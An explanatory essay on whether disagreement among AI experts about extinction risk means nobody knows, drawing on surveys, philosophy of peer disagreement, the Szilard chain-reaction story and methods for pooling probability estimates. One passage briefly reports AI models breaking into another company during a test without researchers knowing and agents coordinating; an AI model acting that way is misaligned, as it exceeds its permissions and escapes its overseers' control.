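# Does expert disagreement mean that nobody knows? What AI experts agree and disagree on

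## What is the claim that experts disagree, so nobody knows?

People argue about many disputed subjects, from diets to interest rates, that since experts give different answers to the same question, nobody knows the answer. An expert here is someone who knows much more about a question than most people do. The argument matters most when the answer has serious consequences and laypeople cannot check it themselves, as is now the case with artificial intelligence (AI).

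The dispute is over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Specialists have argued about this for a long time. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traces the debate to online forums of the 1990s, but much of the public first met it in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). He said that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Within two weeks Jensen Huang, chief executive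 of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%.

A news reader with no training in computer science could reasonably wonder whether any of these people know what they are talking about. Several writers discussed the question that month.

Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, looked at two surveys of AI researchers. In one, estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. In the other, the middle half of the answers lay between 1% and 25%. Hanania wrote that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that here "the field can't agree on anything". The estimates do vary enormously, but his own figures show more agreement than that. About three quarters of the researchers in the second survey answered 1% or more, which is a significant point of agreement when the subject is human extinction.

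Bloomberg asked whether AI will kill us all in an article that the Greek site Insider.gr republished. Its best answer was that nobody knows, and its second best was that AI probably won't, but that the odds are worryingly high. These answers contradict each other if "nobody knows" means that nobody has any evidence, because a person without evidence could not say "probably". They are compatible if it means only that nobody can be sure. Bloomberg also reported in the article that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the era of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ, so two people can agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

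The oddest case is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning. He said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" of the risk, but in the same answer he said that 10% did not seem unreasonable to him. He added that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, as NDTV reported in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* It is fair to ask how he can rule out 1% if nobody can estimate the risk. His stated reason was that humanity has never before created beings that may soon be smarter than itself. That is a good reason not to be confident in any figure, including 1%, but it does not show that 1% is wrong. Hinton later told *The Guardian* that he had used the number to convey that the danger is real and serious, not to make a prediction, in an interview that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).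 His example was that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning.

### Four claims in one phrase

Hanania, Bloomberg and Hinton all said that nobody knows, or something close to it, and they plainly did not all mean the same thing. A person who says it about the risk from AI may be making any of these claims:

1. Nobody knows the exact answer.
2. Nobody knows anything relevant to the answer.
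3. An expert's estimate is no better than anyone else's.
4. People can therefore ignore the risk.

Hardly anyone disputes that nobody knows the exact answer. But some people offer evidence for that modest claim, such as surveys whose results vary widely or a famous professor's admission that he is guessing, and then treat it as showing that people can ignore the risk. It does not show this, because the modest claim can be true while the other three are false.

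Suppose, for example, that three oncologists examine a man whose cancer has spread to his liver. One expects him to live for six months, another for a year, and the third for three years. None of them knows exactly how long he will live, and the longest estimate is six times the shortest. Yet they all agree that he is seriously ill. They also know the type of tumour, how earlier patients with similar scans fared, and which drugs he is likely to tolerate, all of which bear on his prospects. His neighbour's guess of twenty years, based on how well he looks, does not deserve the same weight as their estimates. Nobody would advise the man to delay treatment until the doctors agree on a number.

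### Uncertainty and ignorance

The three oncologists are uncertain, which means they don't know which answer is right but have evidence that makes some answers likelier than others. Ignorance means having no evidence that favours any answer over another. The same doctors would be ignorant about whether the number of hairs on the patient's head was odd or even. They would probably agree on that question, since each would call it fifty-fifty, even though they disagree about a subject they have studied for decades. This is one reason to be wary of judging how much experts know by how much they disagree.

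The comparison does make AI experts look better informed than they are. Oncologists can draw on the records of thousands of earlier patients, but nobody has a record of a species building machines smarter than itself. If any argument pushes the AI case from uncertainty towards ignorance, it is this one. How much relevant knowledge can anybody have without such a record?

Some people who would look like opponents in a headline seem to agree about today's AI systems and to disagree about systems that nobody has built yet. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger, though alarmed about AI, says present chatbots carry a low risk of extinction and that his worry is superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes a contributor to *MIT Technology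 Review* who sees no realistic path from present-day AI capabilities to everyone's death.

Experts also know something about what the risk depends on. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects numerical predictions about AI and later checks their accuracy, found that optimistic and pessimistic forecasters both expected considerably lower risk if AI capabilities advanced more slowly and gave society time to adapt. Insider.gr reports that both groups roughly doubled their risk estimates when the institute told them to assume rapid progress. People with no relevant evidence would have no reason to move their estimates in the same direction. The forecasters could all be making the same mistake about how the danger works, but that is a different objection from saying that nobody knows anything.

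There is a stronger case for the claim that an expert's estimate is no better than anyone else's. International Business Times Australia quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent machine-learning researcher, calling the percentages gut feelings, and Hinton telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that a scientific claim has to be open to refutation and that this one is not, in an article that the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg published as *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?* Huang said on a podcast, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses the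 objection to advise governments, which have to set priorities and do not spend much time worrying about risks such as alien invasion.

These are good objections to the number. A researcher who answers 10% has not measured anything, and 10% from one person and 12% from another should not be treated as two different findings. But the objections apply only to the final percentage, not to most of what goes into it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one popular scenario, in which an AI system wipes out humanity with an engineered virus. He told Vesti.bg that making a virus is like building with Lego without the instructions, because the parts do not assemble themselves and the order of the steps matters. Xing disagrees with other experts, but he draws on knowledge that most people lack, so his view of that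 scenario is worth more than a passer-by's, even if his percentage for human extinction would not be. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is consistent with this, since it opens a series that sets out an evidence-based approach to the same risk.

The remaining claim is that people can ignore the risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canadian members of parliament that "Nobody has a crystal ball" and that AI researchers disagree among themselves (openparliament.ca). Hanania starts from nearly the same premise, but Bengio concluded that governments should take several scenarios seriously, both wonderful and terrible, and pay for research that lets them see further ahead.

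The Business Times reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there's '0% chance' that world will end* (2026) that Huang wants the industry to go "as fast as we can", though he added that companies should never ship unsafe products. His argument does not rest on the claim that nobody knows, because 0% is itself a very precise estimate. Since he rejects 10% as unscientific, he should give the scientific basis for 0%. The two figures also partly answer different questions, because Huang's was about 2030 and Hinton's was about the next ten years. According to Geo News, Hinton replied that Nvidia makes money from fast AI development, and that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, which counts against his own figure as well as Huang's.

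### Who the AI experts are

The term "AI expert" is used loosely for people who know different things, and some of their disagreements seem less strange once it is clear who is speaking about what.

Machine-learning researchers such as Hinton, LeCun and Xing design the methods that let computers learn from data, so they are well placed to say how current systems work, what they can do and where the methods tend to fail. But their training does not by itself teach them how an AI system might escape control, which is a separate field of study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that the least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read about it.

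Safety researchers study how AI systems go wrong, such as whether a system with a goal would resist being switched off, and they know the arguments and experiments best. They are also a self-selected group, because few people would spend a career on a danger they thought imaginary. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells reporters he thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies. Hubinger belongs to both this group and the next.

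Staff at the laboratories that build frontier models see the models before release and know how the companies make decisions, which outsiders can only infer. Coxon, who worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, says that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. His testimony is useful, but the public cannot check it. Staff also work for companies with their own interests. The Los Angeles Times mentions the suspicion that large AI companies play up the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. That motive is a less likely explanation for a resignation like Coxon's.

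Forecasters know less about AI than any of these people but more about making predictions. The best, whom researchers call superforecasters, have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. They are practised at assigning probabilities to events and considering how often similar predictions came true. In the Forecasting Research Institute's polls, they worry less about an AI catastrophe than the AI experts do. This could reflect better judgement or less knowledge of the technology, and working out which is one of the harder questions in the dispute.

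Social scientists (economists, political scientists, historians of technology) study how firms, workers and governments respond to new inventions. Reporters ask them about extinction less often, even though much of the optimists' case is about society. Optimists point out, according to the Los Angeles Times, that nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug did not bring the disasters people feared, because people and governments fixed problems as they came up. Even someone who understands neural networks perfectly may have no special insight into whether that pattern will hold.

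Security specialists know how attackers get into systems and what stops them. That knowledge became more relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the researchers running it being aware. METR, an independent research group, investigated how hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) managed to coordinate. Biosecurity specialists do similar work on laboratories and pathogens.

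The engineered virus that Xing doubts involves several of these fields. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether a future model could design it, a virologist whether anyone could grow it, and a security specialist whether a laboratory's checks would catch the order. Any one of them who estimates the probability of human extinction is partly guessing about the others' subjects.

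## When does disagreement show that experts lack knowledge?

People who say that experts disagree, so nobody knows, rarely explain how they get from the first half of the sentence to the second. Written out in steps, the argument seems to be this:

1. Competent people disagree about a question.
2. At most one of their answers is right.
3. So some of these people are wrong.
4. So none of them knows the answer.
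5. So nobody knows anything about the subject.

The first three steps are often true. The fourth is true in some cases, and sceptics have serious arguments for it. The fifth almost never follows, although people need it to dismiss a subject altogether.

Step 1 fails if people are answering different questions, as Huang and Hinton partly were when they gave 0% and 10%. Step 2 fails if the answers are compatible. For example, if one geologist expects a volcano to erupt within fifty years and another expects it to erupt within ten, they can both be right.

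### How many experts can be right

Suppose the first two steps do hold. A hundred historians try to date an old letter, and 50 say the 1610s, 30 the 1620s and 20 the 1630s. At most one of these decades is correct, so at most 50 of the historians are right. A reader who believes a historian picked at random will be right at most half the time.

The same holds for any split. If the shares of experts behind three answers are s₁, s₂ and s₃, and the probabilities that those answers are right are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then the chance that a randomly chosen expert is right is s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃. Since the answers exclude one another, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so this chance can't exceed the largest share. For the historians it is 0.5p₁ + 0.3p₂ + 0.2p₃, which reaches 0.5 only if the 1610s is certain to be the right answer.

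This part of the argument works, and it gets stronger as opinions scatter. If a hundred historians gave a hundred different dates, at most one of them could be right. But the limit applies to the average expert, and the best one may do far better. Being right half the time can also be impressive. Someone who knew only that the letter was written between 1500 and 1800 would guess the right decade about 3% of the time.

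The limit does not apply to estimates of probability, and many disagreements about AI are over such estimates. If one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and another gives 60%, rain would not refute either forecast, because both allowed for it. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

The physicist Enrico Fermi gave an estimate of this kind when Isidor Rabi, another physicist, asked him about the prospects for a nuclear chain reaction, the process behind atomic bombs. Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when pressed, said he meant 10%, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on a campaign website about the dangers of AI. Chain reactions turned out to work, and Fermi himself ran the first reactor in 1942. His 10% may still have been sensible given what he knew at the time, since about one in ten of the events that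 a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen.

Two people can reasonably give different probabilities for the same claim if they have different information. Suppose a playing card lies face down on a table. Someone who has seen nothing should put the chance that it is a heart at 25%, while someone who glimpsed that it was red should say 50%.

Wide disagreement gives the sceptic some support. If experts have the same evidence, and it supports one particular figure, at most one of their differing estimates is exactly right. This matters little if the estimates are 10% and 12%, but it matters more if they range from 0.1% to 100%, as they did in one of the surveys Hanania looked at, because some of those researchers must then be far from whatever figure the evidence supports.

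### The sceptic's best case

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 by logic alone. If thirty pupils do a long division and ten get it wrong, the other twenty may still know the answer. To reach step 4, a sceptic has to explain why even the people who are right don't know that they are right.

One very old explanation comes from the Greek sceptics. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus describes five patterns of argument, or modes, that they used to make people suspend judgement. One starts from disagreement, which he says is endless among both philosophers and ordinary people. Another starts from the fact that things look different to different observers. The other three are meant to stop anyone from settling the dispute.

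Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe. The first cites a stress test, and the second asks why anyone should trust it. If the first engineer offers a proof that the test is reliable, she will have to prove that the proof is sound, and so on forever. If she says the test is reliable because it gave the right answer about this bridge, she is arguing in a circle. If she assumes the test is reliable, the second engineer has just as much right to assume that it isn't.

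It is hard to say what is wrong with this argument, but if it works, it works against nearly everything. Sextus himself says that every matter of inquiry falls under the modes, and a determined questioner could demand a proof of a proof that the bridge exists. That demand is just as hard to meet when everyone agrees, so the argument gives no special reason to doubt the subjects experts disagree about.

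Ancient scepticism also doesn't support dismissing a danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, which places him in the second or third century CE, explains that sceptics of his school questioned whether belief is rational, whereas modern sceptics question whether knowledge is possible. Sextus's school was skilled at finding an equally good argument against any argument. A faithful follower would therefore suspend judgement about whether AI is dangerous and about whether it is safe.

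Modern philosophers have a narrower argument that does depend on disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates it with a case from David Christensen. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to their dinner bill and split it evenly. One of them does the sum in his head and gets $43 each. Another gets $45. The two have always been equally good at this, and neither is more tired or drunk than the other. Christensen thinks the first friend should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

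This is the conciliatory view of disagreement, which Richard Feldman and Adam Elga also defend. In its simplest form, the view is that people who are equally likely to be right should give each other's opinions equal weight. If one is 70% confident of a claim and the other is 30% confident, both should move to 50%. They average their confidence, not their answers, so nobody at the restaurant should conclude that the share is $44. The first friend also can't conclude that the second must be bad at arithmetic tonight just because she didn't get $43. He needs a reason that doesn't depend on his own answer, just as someone whose thermometer reads 72 can't conclude from that reading alone that a neighbour's, which reads 75, is broken.

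Step 4 looks correct in the restaurant case, because until somebody redoes the sum, neither friend knows the share, even if one of them has it right. Disagreement can show a lack of knowledge when people have the same evidence, are equally good at judging it, and have no independent reason to favour either side. AI experts seldom fit this description exactly, because a virologist and a machine-learning researcher know different things. But usually nobody can say which of them is better placed to judge the overall risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this plausibly calls for the same response as a dispute between equals. That seems right, because a researcher who has no idea whether her opponent is better informed has little reason to assume that she is the one who is correct.

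Even if a disagreement leaves people unsure who is right, their answers can still narrow down the possibilities. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two students, Janice and Danny, compare their mathematics homework. When their answers differ, each is right 40% of the time, and both are wrong the other 20%. After a disagreement, Danny should have only 40% confidence in his own answer, so he doesn't know that it is right. But there is an 80% chance that one of the two answers is correct. Since a mathematics problem may have any number of possible answers, a classmate who hadn't done the homework would learn a great deal from seeing both.

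The conciliatory view can thus support a sceptic's argument up to step 4, but not step 5. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Jonathan Matheson's work lists several problems with the view, including that people's beliefs would keep changing with the opinions of others. The oddest problem is that the view seems to undermine itself. Many able philosophers reject it, so a philosopher who accepts it ought to become less confident in it on meeting them.

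### Why the evidence still matters

Philosophers on the other side hold the steadfast view, that a person can reasonably keep a belief after learning that an equal disagrees. Peter van Inwagen defends it by pointing out that people have insights they can't fully pass on. Feldman replies that the opponent has such insights too. If two people with good eyesight look at the same lawn, and one sees the dean there while the other sees nobody, each has an experience the other lacks, but both should begin to wonder whether they are right.

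Thomas Kelly's objection is harder to answer. In 2005 he argued that an expert's opinion mostly reflects the evidence the expert has seen, so someone who has already weighed that evidence counts it twice if they add the expert's opinion to it. This can't be quite right, because the opinion also shows how a competent person read the evidence, and people often misread evidence. Kelly later proposed the total evidence view, on which a reasonable belief depends on all the evidence a person has, including both the original evidence and other people's opinions about it.

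For example, suppose two doctors study the same scan, which supports a 20% chance of cancer. The first reads it correctly and says 20%, while the second misreads it and says 80%. If they give each other's estimates equal weight, they both end up at 50%, regardless of what the scan supports. On Kelly's view, what the scan supports still matters. The first doctor should adjust a little, because a competent colleague disagrees, but the second should adjust much more.

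One could fairly object that the second doctor can't follow this advice, because she also thinks the scan favours her. Kelly's view explains what makes a belief reasonable, but not how to recognise which side has the better evidence. A patient who can't read scans is even less able to tell. But step 4 is a claim about the doctors, namely that *none* of the experts knows the answer. One of them may have excellent reasons for her diagnosis even though the patient can't tell which one she is. People often say "nobody knows" when they mean that they can't tell who does, and this confusion probably explains some of the claim's appeal.

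### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine.

Rutherford had a good reason for saying so. Experimenters were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so the protons had to travel very fast, and most missed. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article explains that accelerating them took much more energy than the reactions released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context, and compares the method to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at the CERN laboratory.

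Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, which would set off four, then eight. After eighty doublings, more than a million billion billion nuclei would be reacting, and the experimenter would have supplied only the first neutron. Europhysics News (2011) notes that Rutherford's claim is true of a single reaction, but that a chain reaction changes the situation.

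Rutherford and Szilard both accepted that the nucleus holds an enormous amount of energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* even says that Rutherford feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. How far the two men disagreed depends on which account of Rutherford's speech is accurate. In one, he limited his claim to the means and knowledge available in 1933, and Szilard could have accepted that. In another, he said that scientists were not likely ever to control atomic energy on a commercial scale, and he was wrong about that.

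In 1933, Szilard had good reasons to believe that a chain reaction would work if a suitable element existed, but he had no evidence that one did. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein went through Szilard's 1934 patent and found a good idea mixed with a lot of confusion. Szilard relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and one of the reactions he proposed, in beryllium, would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks that a physicist who read the patent at the time could reasonably have dismissed it.

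Szilard kept at it anyway. Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, writes that Szilard was the only person to concentrate on these problems for more than five years. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting. Uranium was the element Szilard had been looking for, and he already knew what the discovery might mean.

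Szilard's case shows that one person can have a correct and well-supported idea while most of a field is sceptical or has never heard of it. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because people tell his story since he was vindicated, and don't tell stories about the many lone inventors who also had an incomplete idea but never found a suitable material.

An essay in UnHerd imagines an educated reader in the early 1930s who knows that Rutherford dismisses atomic power and that Rutherford's former collaborator, Frederick Soddy, had argued as early as 1909 that it was possible. The reader can't check the physics. The essay concludes that he should have been uncertain and a bit scared, and draws the same conclusion about AI. The case for uncertainty seems hard to dispute. Whether to be scared depends on how likely the danger is and how bad it would be, and the fact that two eminent scientists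 disagree doesn't settle that.

### What the experts still agree on

The last step fails even if step 4 succeeds. In the restaurant example, neither friend knows whether the share is $43 or $45, but both know that it is more than $40. Another diner, who has only $20 in her wallet, can safely conclude that she needs to find a cash machine.

If several rival answers all imply the same claim, that claim is true if any of them is right. So if there is a 90% chance that one of the answers is right, there is at least a 90% chance that the shared claim is true, even if no single answer has more than a 40% chance. Two AI researchers who put the risk of extinction at 2% and 40% disagree widely, but both think the risk is well above zero. They could both be wrong, but the gap between their estimates doesn't show that they are. A critic would have to find a fault in the reasons they share.

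Experts who disagree also share premises, as Rutherford and Szilard did about the energy in the nucleus. An expert who can't answer the main question may still know which experiments have failed, which arguments contain mistakes, and what sort of discovery would settle it.

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that when experts disagree about some things, this can strengthen the case for the claims they agree on. A sceptic might object that people who reason too badly to agree about one thing shouldn't be trusted about another. But experts may disagree because they have different evidence or background beliefs, without anyone being irrational. Even if some are irrational, it doesn't follow that they all are. If the rational ones accept the shared claim along with everybody else, it probably has good evidence behind it.

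Dellsén goes further and argues that disagreement on other questions in a field can be a positive reason to trust what its experts agree on. Experts may agree because they have examined the evidence critically, or because they have followed each other. If they were following each other, they would presumably agree on neighbouring questions too. So if they disagree on those questions, conformity is a less likely explanation for their consensus.

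As a hypothetical example, suppose a layperson is 80% sure that a field's consensus rests on good evidence rather than conformity. She thinks a careful field would be divided on other questions 90% of the time, and a conformist field 30% of the time. She then learns that this field is divided. The weights of the two explanations are now 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for careful and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for conformist, so her confidence should rise to 0.72 / 0.78, or about 92%. If she thought both kinds of field were equally likely to be divided, her confidence would stay at 80%, so the result depends on how much more often she expects careful fields to be divided.

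Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* later made a related argument about people who reject the majority view itself. A majority can be more likely to be right than its individual members. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and they decide independently, the majority will be correct about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the figure falls to 60%. A few dissenters are evidence that not everyone has been copying.

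Dellsén gives an example of 100 experts, at least 51 of whom accept a theory. A layperson thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, meaning that virtually all of the other 49 adopted the majority's opinion. Otherwise, each of the 49 has an independent 90% chance of judging the theory correctly. Even if the theory is true, all 49 would then accept it only about 0.6% of the time. Complete agreement is therefore a little suspicious, because it is much more likely under groupthink than under independent judgement. On these figures, support from 95 of the 100 experts is the best evidence for the theory, and support from all 100 is only about as good as support from 86.

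The conformity he has in mind does happen. In the early twentieth century, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. N-rays do not exist, but several other French physicists then reported seeing them, and many of their colleagues accepted the discovery.

Both of Dellsén's arguments apply only when experts have a consensus, so neither helps anyone choose an answer when experts split 50/30/20 or supports any particular percentage for the risk from AI. He restricts the 2018 argument to factual questions within the same area of expertise, so physicists who argue about the existence of God don't make their physics more credible. He also says that other evidence can outweigh this kind of support. The later argument doesn't apply to matters such as the shape of the Earth, where experts are very unlikely to be wrong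 and their unanimity needs no special explanation.

Dellsén contrasts a field that conforms with one that doesn't, but a field can also contain several groups that each conform internally. This matters for AI in particular, because safety researchers might pick up their worries from each other, and optimists might pick up their optimism from colleagues at the same companies. An outsider would then see plenty of disagreement even though there was very little independent thought. Agreement between the groups would still be some evidence, because they had not simply copied each other, but a hundred people in two such groups might provide little more evidence than two people.

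## How much can be learned from experts who give different numbers?

AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, led Hanania to say the field can't agree on anything. In it, people who had published at leading AI venues estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A quarter answered 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

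According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51% of the AI researchers surveyed gave extinction a chance of at least 10%. Someone new to the subject can learn from this that AI researchers are not nearly unanimous, either in thinking extinction is a fantasy or in expecting it. The survey measures opinions, which are evidence about the risk itself only if the researchers know something about it.

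Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose three surveyors put the chance that a flood will destroy a £400,000 house at 1%, 10% and 25%. The owner's expected loss is £4,000 on the lowest estimate and £100,000 on the highest. If insurance costs £2,000, it is worth buying on all three estimates. If it costs £20,000, it is worth buying on the two higher estimates but not on the lowest. The owner needs to know which surveyor is right only if the price is between £4,000 and £100,000.

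A reader who commented on Hanania's article argued similarly that a 2% chance of extinction from AI calls for much the same policy as a 17% chance, because governments should try to make either one far smaller. This is convincing for precautions that require little sacrifice, but less so for those that require a lot, such as giving up advanced AI for several decades, where a reasonable person could reach different answers at 1% and 25%.

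### Three ways to combine estimates

Someone who needs a single figure has to combine the experts' answers, which statisticians call pooling. For example, three experts might answer 1%, 10% and 25%.

The median is the middle answer, 10%. The mean is the sum divided by three, which is 12%. The third common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The answers of 1%, 10% and 25% correspond to odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, about 0.072, which corresponds to a probability of 0.072/1.072, or about 6.7%.

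The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless or absurd, because making the highest or lowest answer more extreme doesn't change it. If the highest expert said 90% instead of 25%, the median would still be 10%, but the mean would rise to about 34%. This is also the median's weakness, since the expert who said 90% might know something the others don't.

The mean makes sense to someone who thinks that one of the experts has the right probability but has no idea which. Each expert then has a one in three chance of being right, so the overall probability is a third of 1% plus a third of 10% plus a third of 25%, which is 12%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on these grounds and also points out a flaw in the geometric method. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and each of three experts gives a different horse a 50% chance and the other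 two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every horse about 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100% even though one of them has to win, whereas the mean gives each horse a third.

People who prefer the geometric mean of the odds say that the ordinary mean ignores differences between very low estimates. The mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and so is the mean of 10% and one in a trillion, although an expert who says one in a trillion is making a much stronger claim. *Support for geometric pooling* gives a more theoretical reason. An ideal reasoner would update on each expert's probability as evidence. Mathematicians have proved that, if everyone starts from the same probabilities, the ordinary mean can't match the result of this updating except in trivial cases. The geometric method isn't ruled out in the same way.

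A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, both the median and the geometric method consistently beat the mean on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus can check this because the answers to its questions become known. Nobody has a set of answered questions about human extinction, so it is hard to know whether the result applies there.

The commenters' best examples show why no formula for combining estimates works in every case. In one, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which is far too high. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million, which is much more sensible. In the other, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine say the chance is tiny because the sequence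 is long. The tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, so here the outlier is the one to trust. The ten numbers could be the same in both cases, and only someone who knew the reasons behind them could tell whether to trust the outlier.

For the three experts, the choice of method changes the result by less than a factor of two, from 6.7% to 12%, although their own estimates differ by a factor of 25. The choice matters more for the survey as a whole. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3%, well above the 12% from averaging the quartiles, because a quarter of the researchers answered 25% or more and some answered 100%. Newspapers could truthfully report the same survey as "10%" or "18%".

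### What if someone answers zero?

Suppose a fourth expert says there is no risk at all. Three of the answers are still 1%, 10% and 25%, but the pooled figures change:

| Method | 1%, 10%, 25% | 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5.5% |
| Mean | 12% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 6.7% | 0% |

The geometric method multiplies the experts' odds together, so a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. A single answer of 100% makes it 100%, because the odds are infinite. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that researchers' answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey ran from 0% to 100%. The geometric mean of their odds would be undefined, because calculating it would mean multiplying zero by infinity.

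Most people who answer 0% presumably mean that the chance is too small to bother with. If they meant it literally, no evidence could change their minds, because evidence multiplies a person's odds, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. An analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on which one. In the example, 0.1% gives a pooled figure of about 2.4%, and one in a million gives about 0.4%. Since the expert didn't say what number he meant, it is probably better to use the median.

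### Why an average can beat the people in it

Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, a talk by the social scientist Scott Page, gives a formula for how accurate a group's mean is. He calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Here diversity is the variance of the estimates, meaning the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's mean.

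For example, if three people guess that a 25-year-old tree is 10, 20 and 60 years old, their mean guess is 30. That is off by 5, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual guesses are off by 15, 5 and 35, and the squares of these errors (225, 25 and 1,225) average 491.7. The guesses differ from their mean by 20, 10 and 30, and the squares of these differences average 466.7. The theorem holds because 491.7 − 466.7 = 25, the crowd's squared error.

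Since a variance can't be negative, the mean can't do worse than the average member by this measure, and it does better whenever members disagree. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that this is a mathematical fact, and that the average also beats an answer picked at random under many other ways of measuring error. A layperson who would otherwise pick an expert at random therefore has reason to use the average instead.

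But even with the theorem, the disagreement among the guesses doesn't show whether their mean is accurate, because nobody can calculate the crowd's error without knowing the true value. If the tree were 80 years old, the three guesses would still have a diversity of 466.7, but the crowd's squared error would be 2,500.

The theorem also doesn't show that the mean beats every member of the group. The person who guessed 20 was just as close to the truth as the crowd, and a botanist who had counted the rings would have been closer. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects to using the theorem to argue for adopting the average view. The objection seems right for anyone with a good reason to think she is better informed than a typical member, but it gives less support to people who merely feel better informed.

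The most serious limit concerns errors that people share. In other slides, Page gives a formula for how large a crowd's squared error will be on average:

expected squared error = B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n

B is the bias, or how far off the estimates are on average. Var is how much each person's estimate varies for reasons of their own, n is the number of people, and Cov is how much their errors tend to go in the same direction.

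Suppose people guess the weight of an ox, and a trick of the light makes it look 10 kilograms heavier than it is. Each person's guess has a variance of 400, so its expected squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. If a hundred people guess independently, the expected squared error of their average is 100 + 4 = 104. More guesses can't bring it below 100, because the light affects every guess. If the guessers talk to each other, so that any two people's errors have a covariance of 100, the expected squared error of the average of a hundred guesses is about 203.

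If AI researchers share a mistaken assumption about how AI systems will behave, averaging their estimates won't remove the resulting error. The average could be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

### What counts as independent

Two estimates are independent if knowing the error in one doesn't help you predict the error in the other. Two witnesses who saw a car crash from different windows give nearly independent accounts, but two people who read the same newspaper report of it don't.

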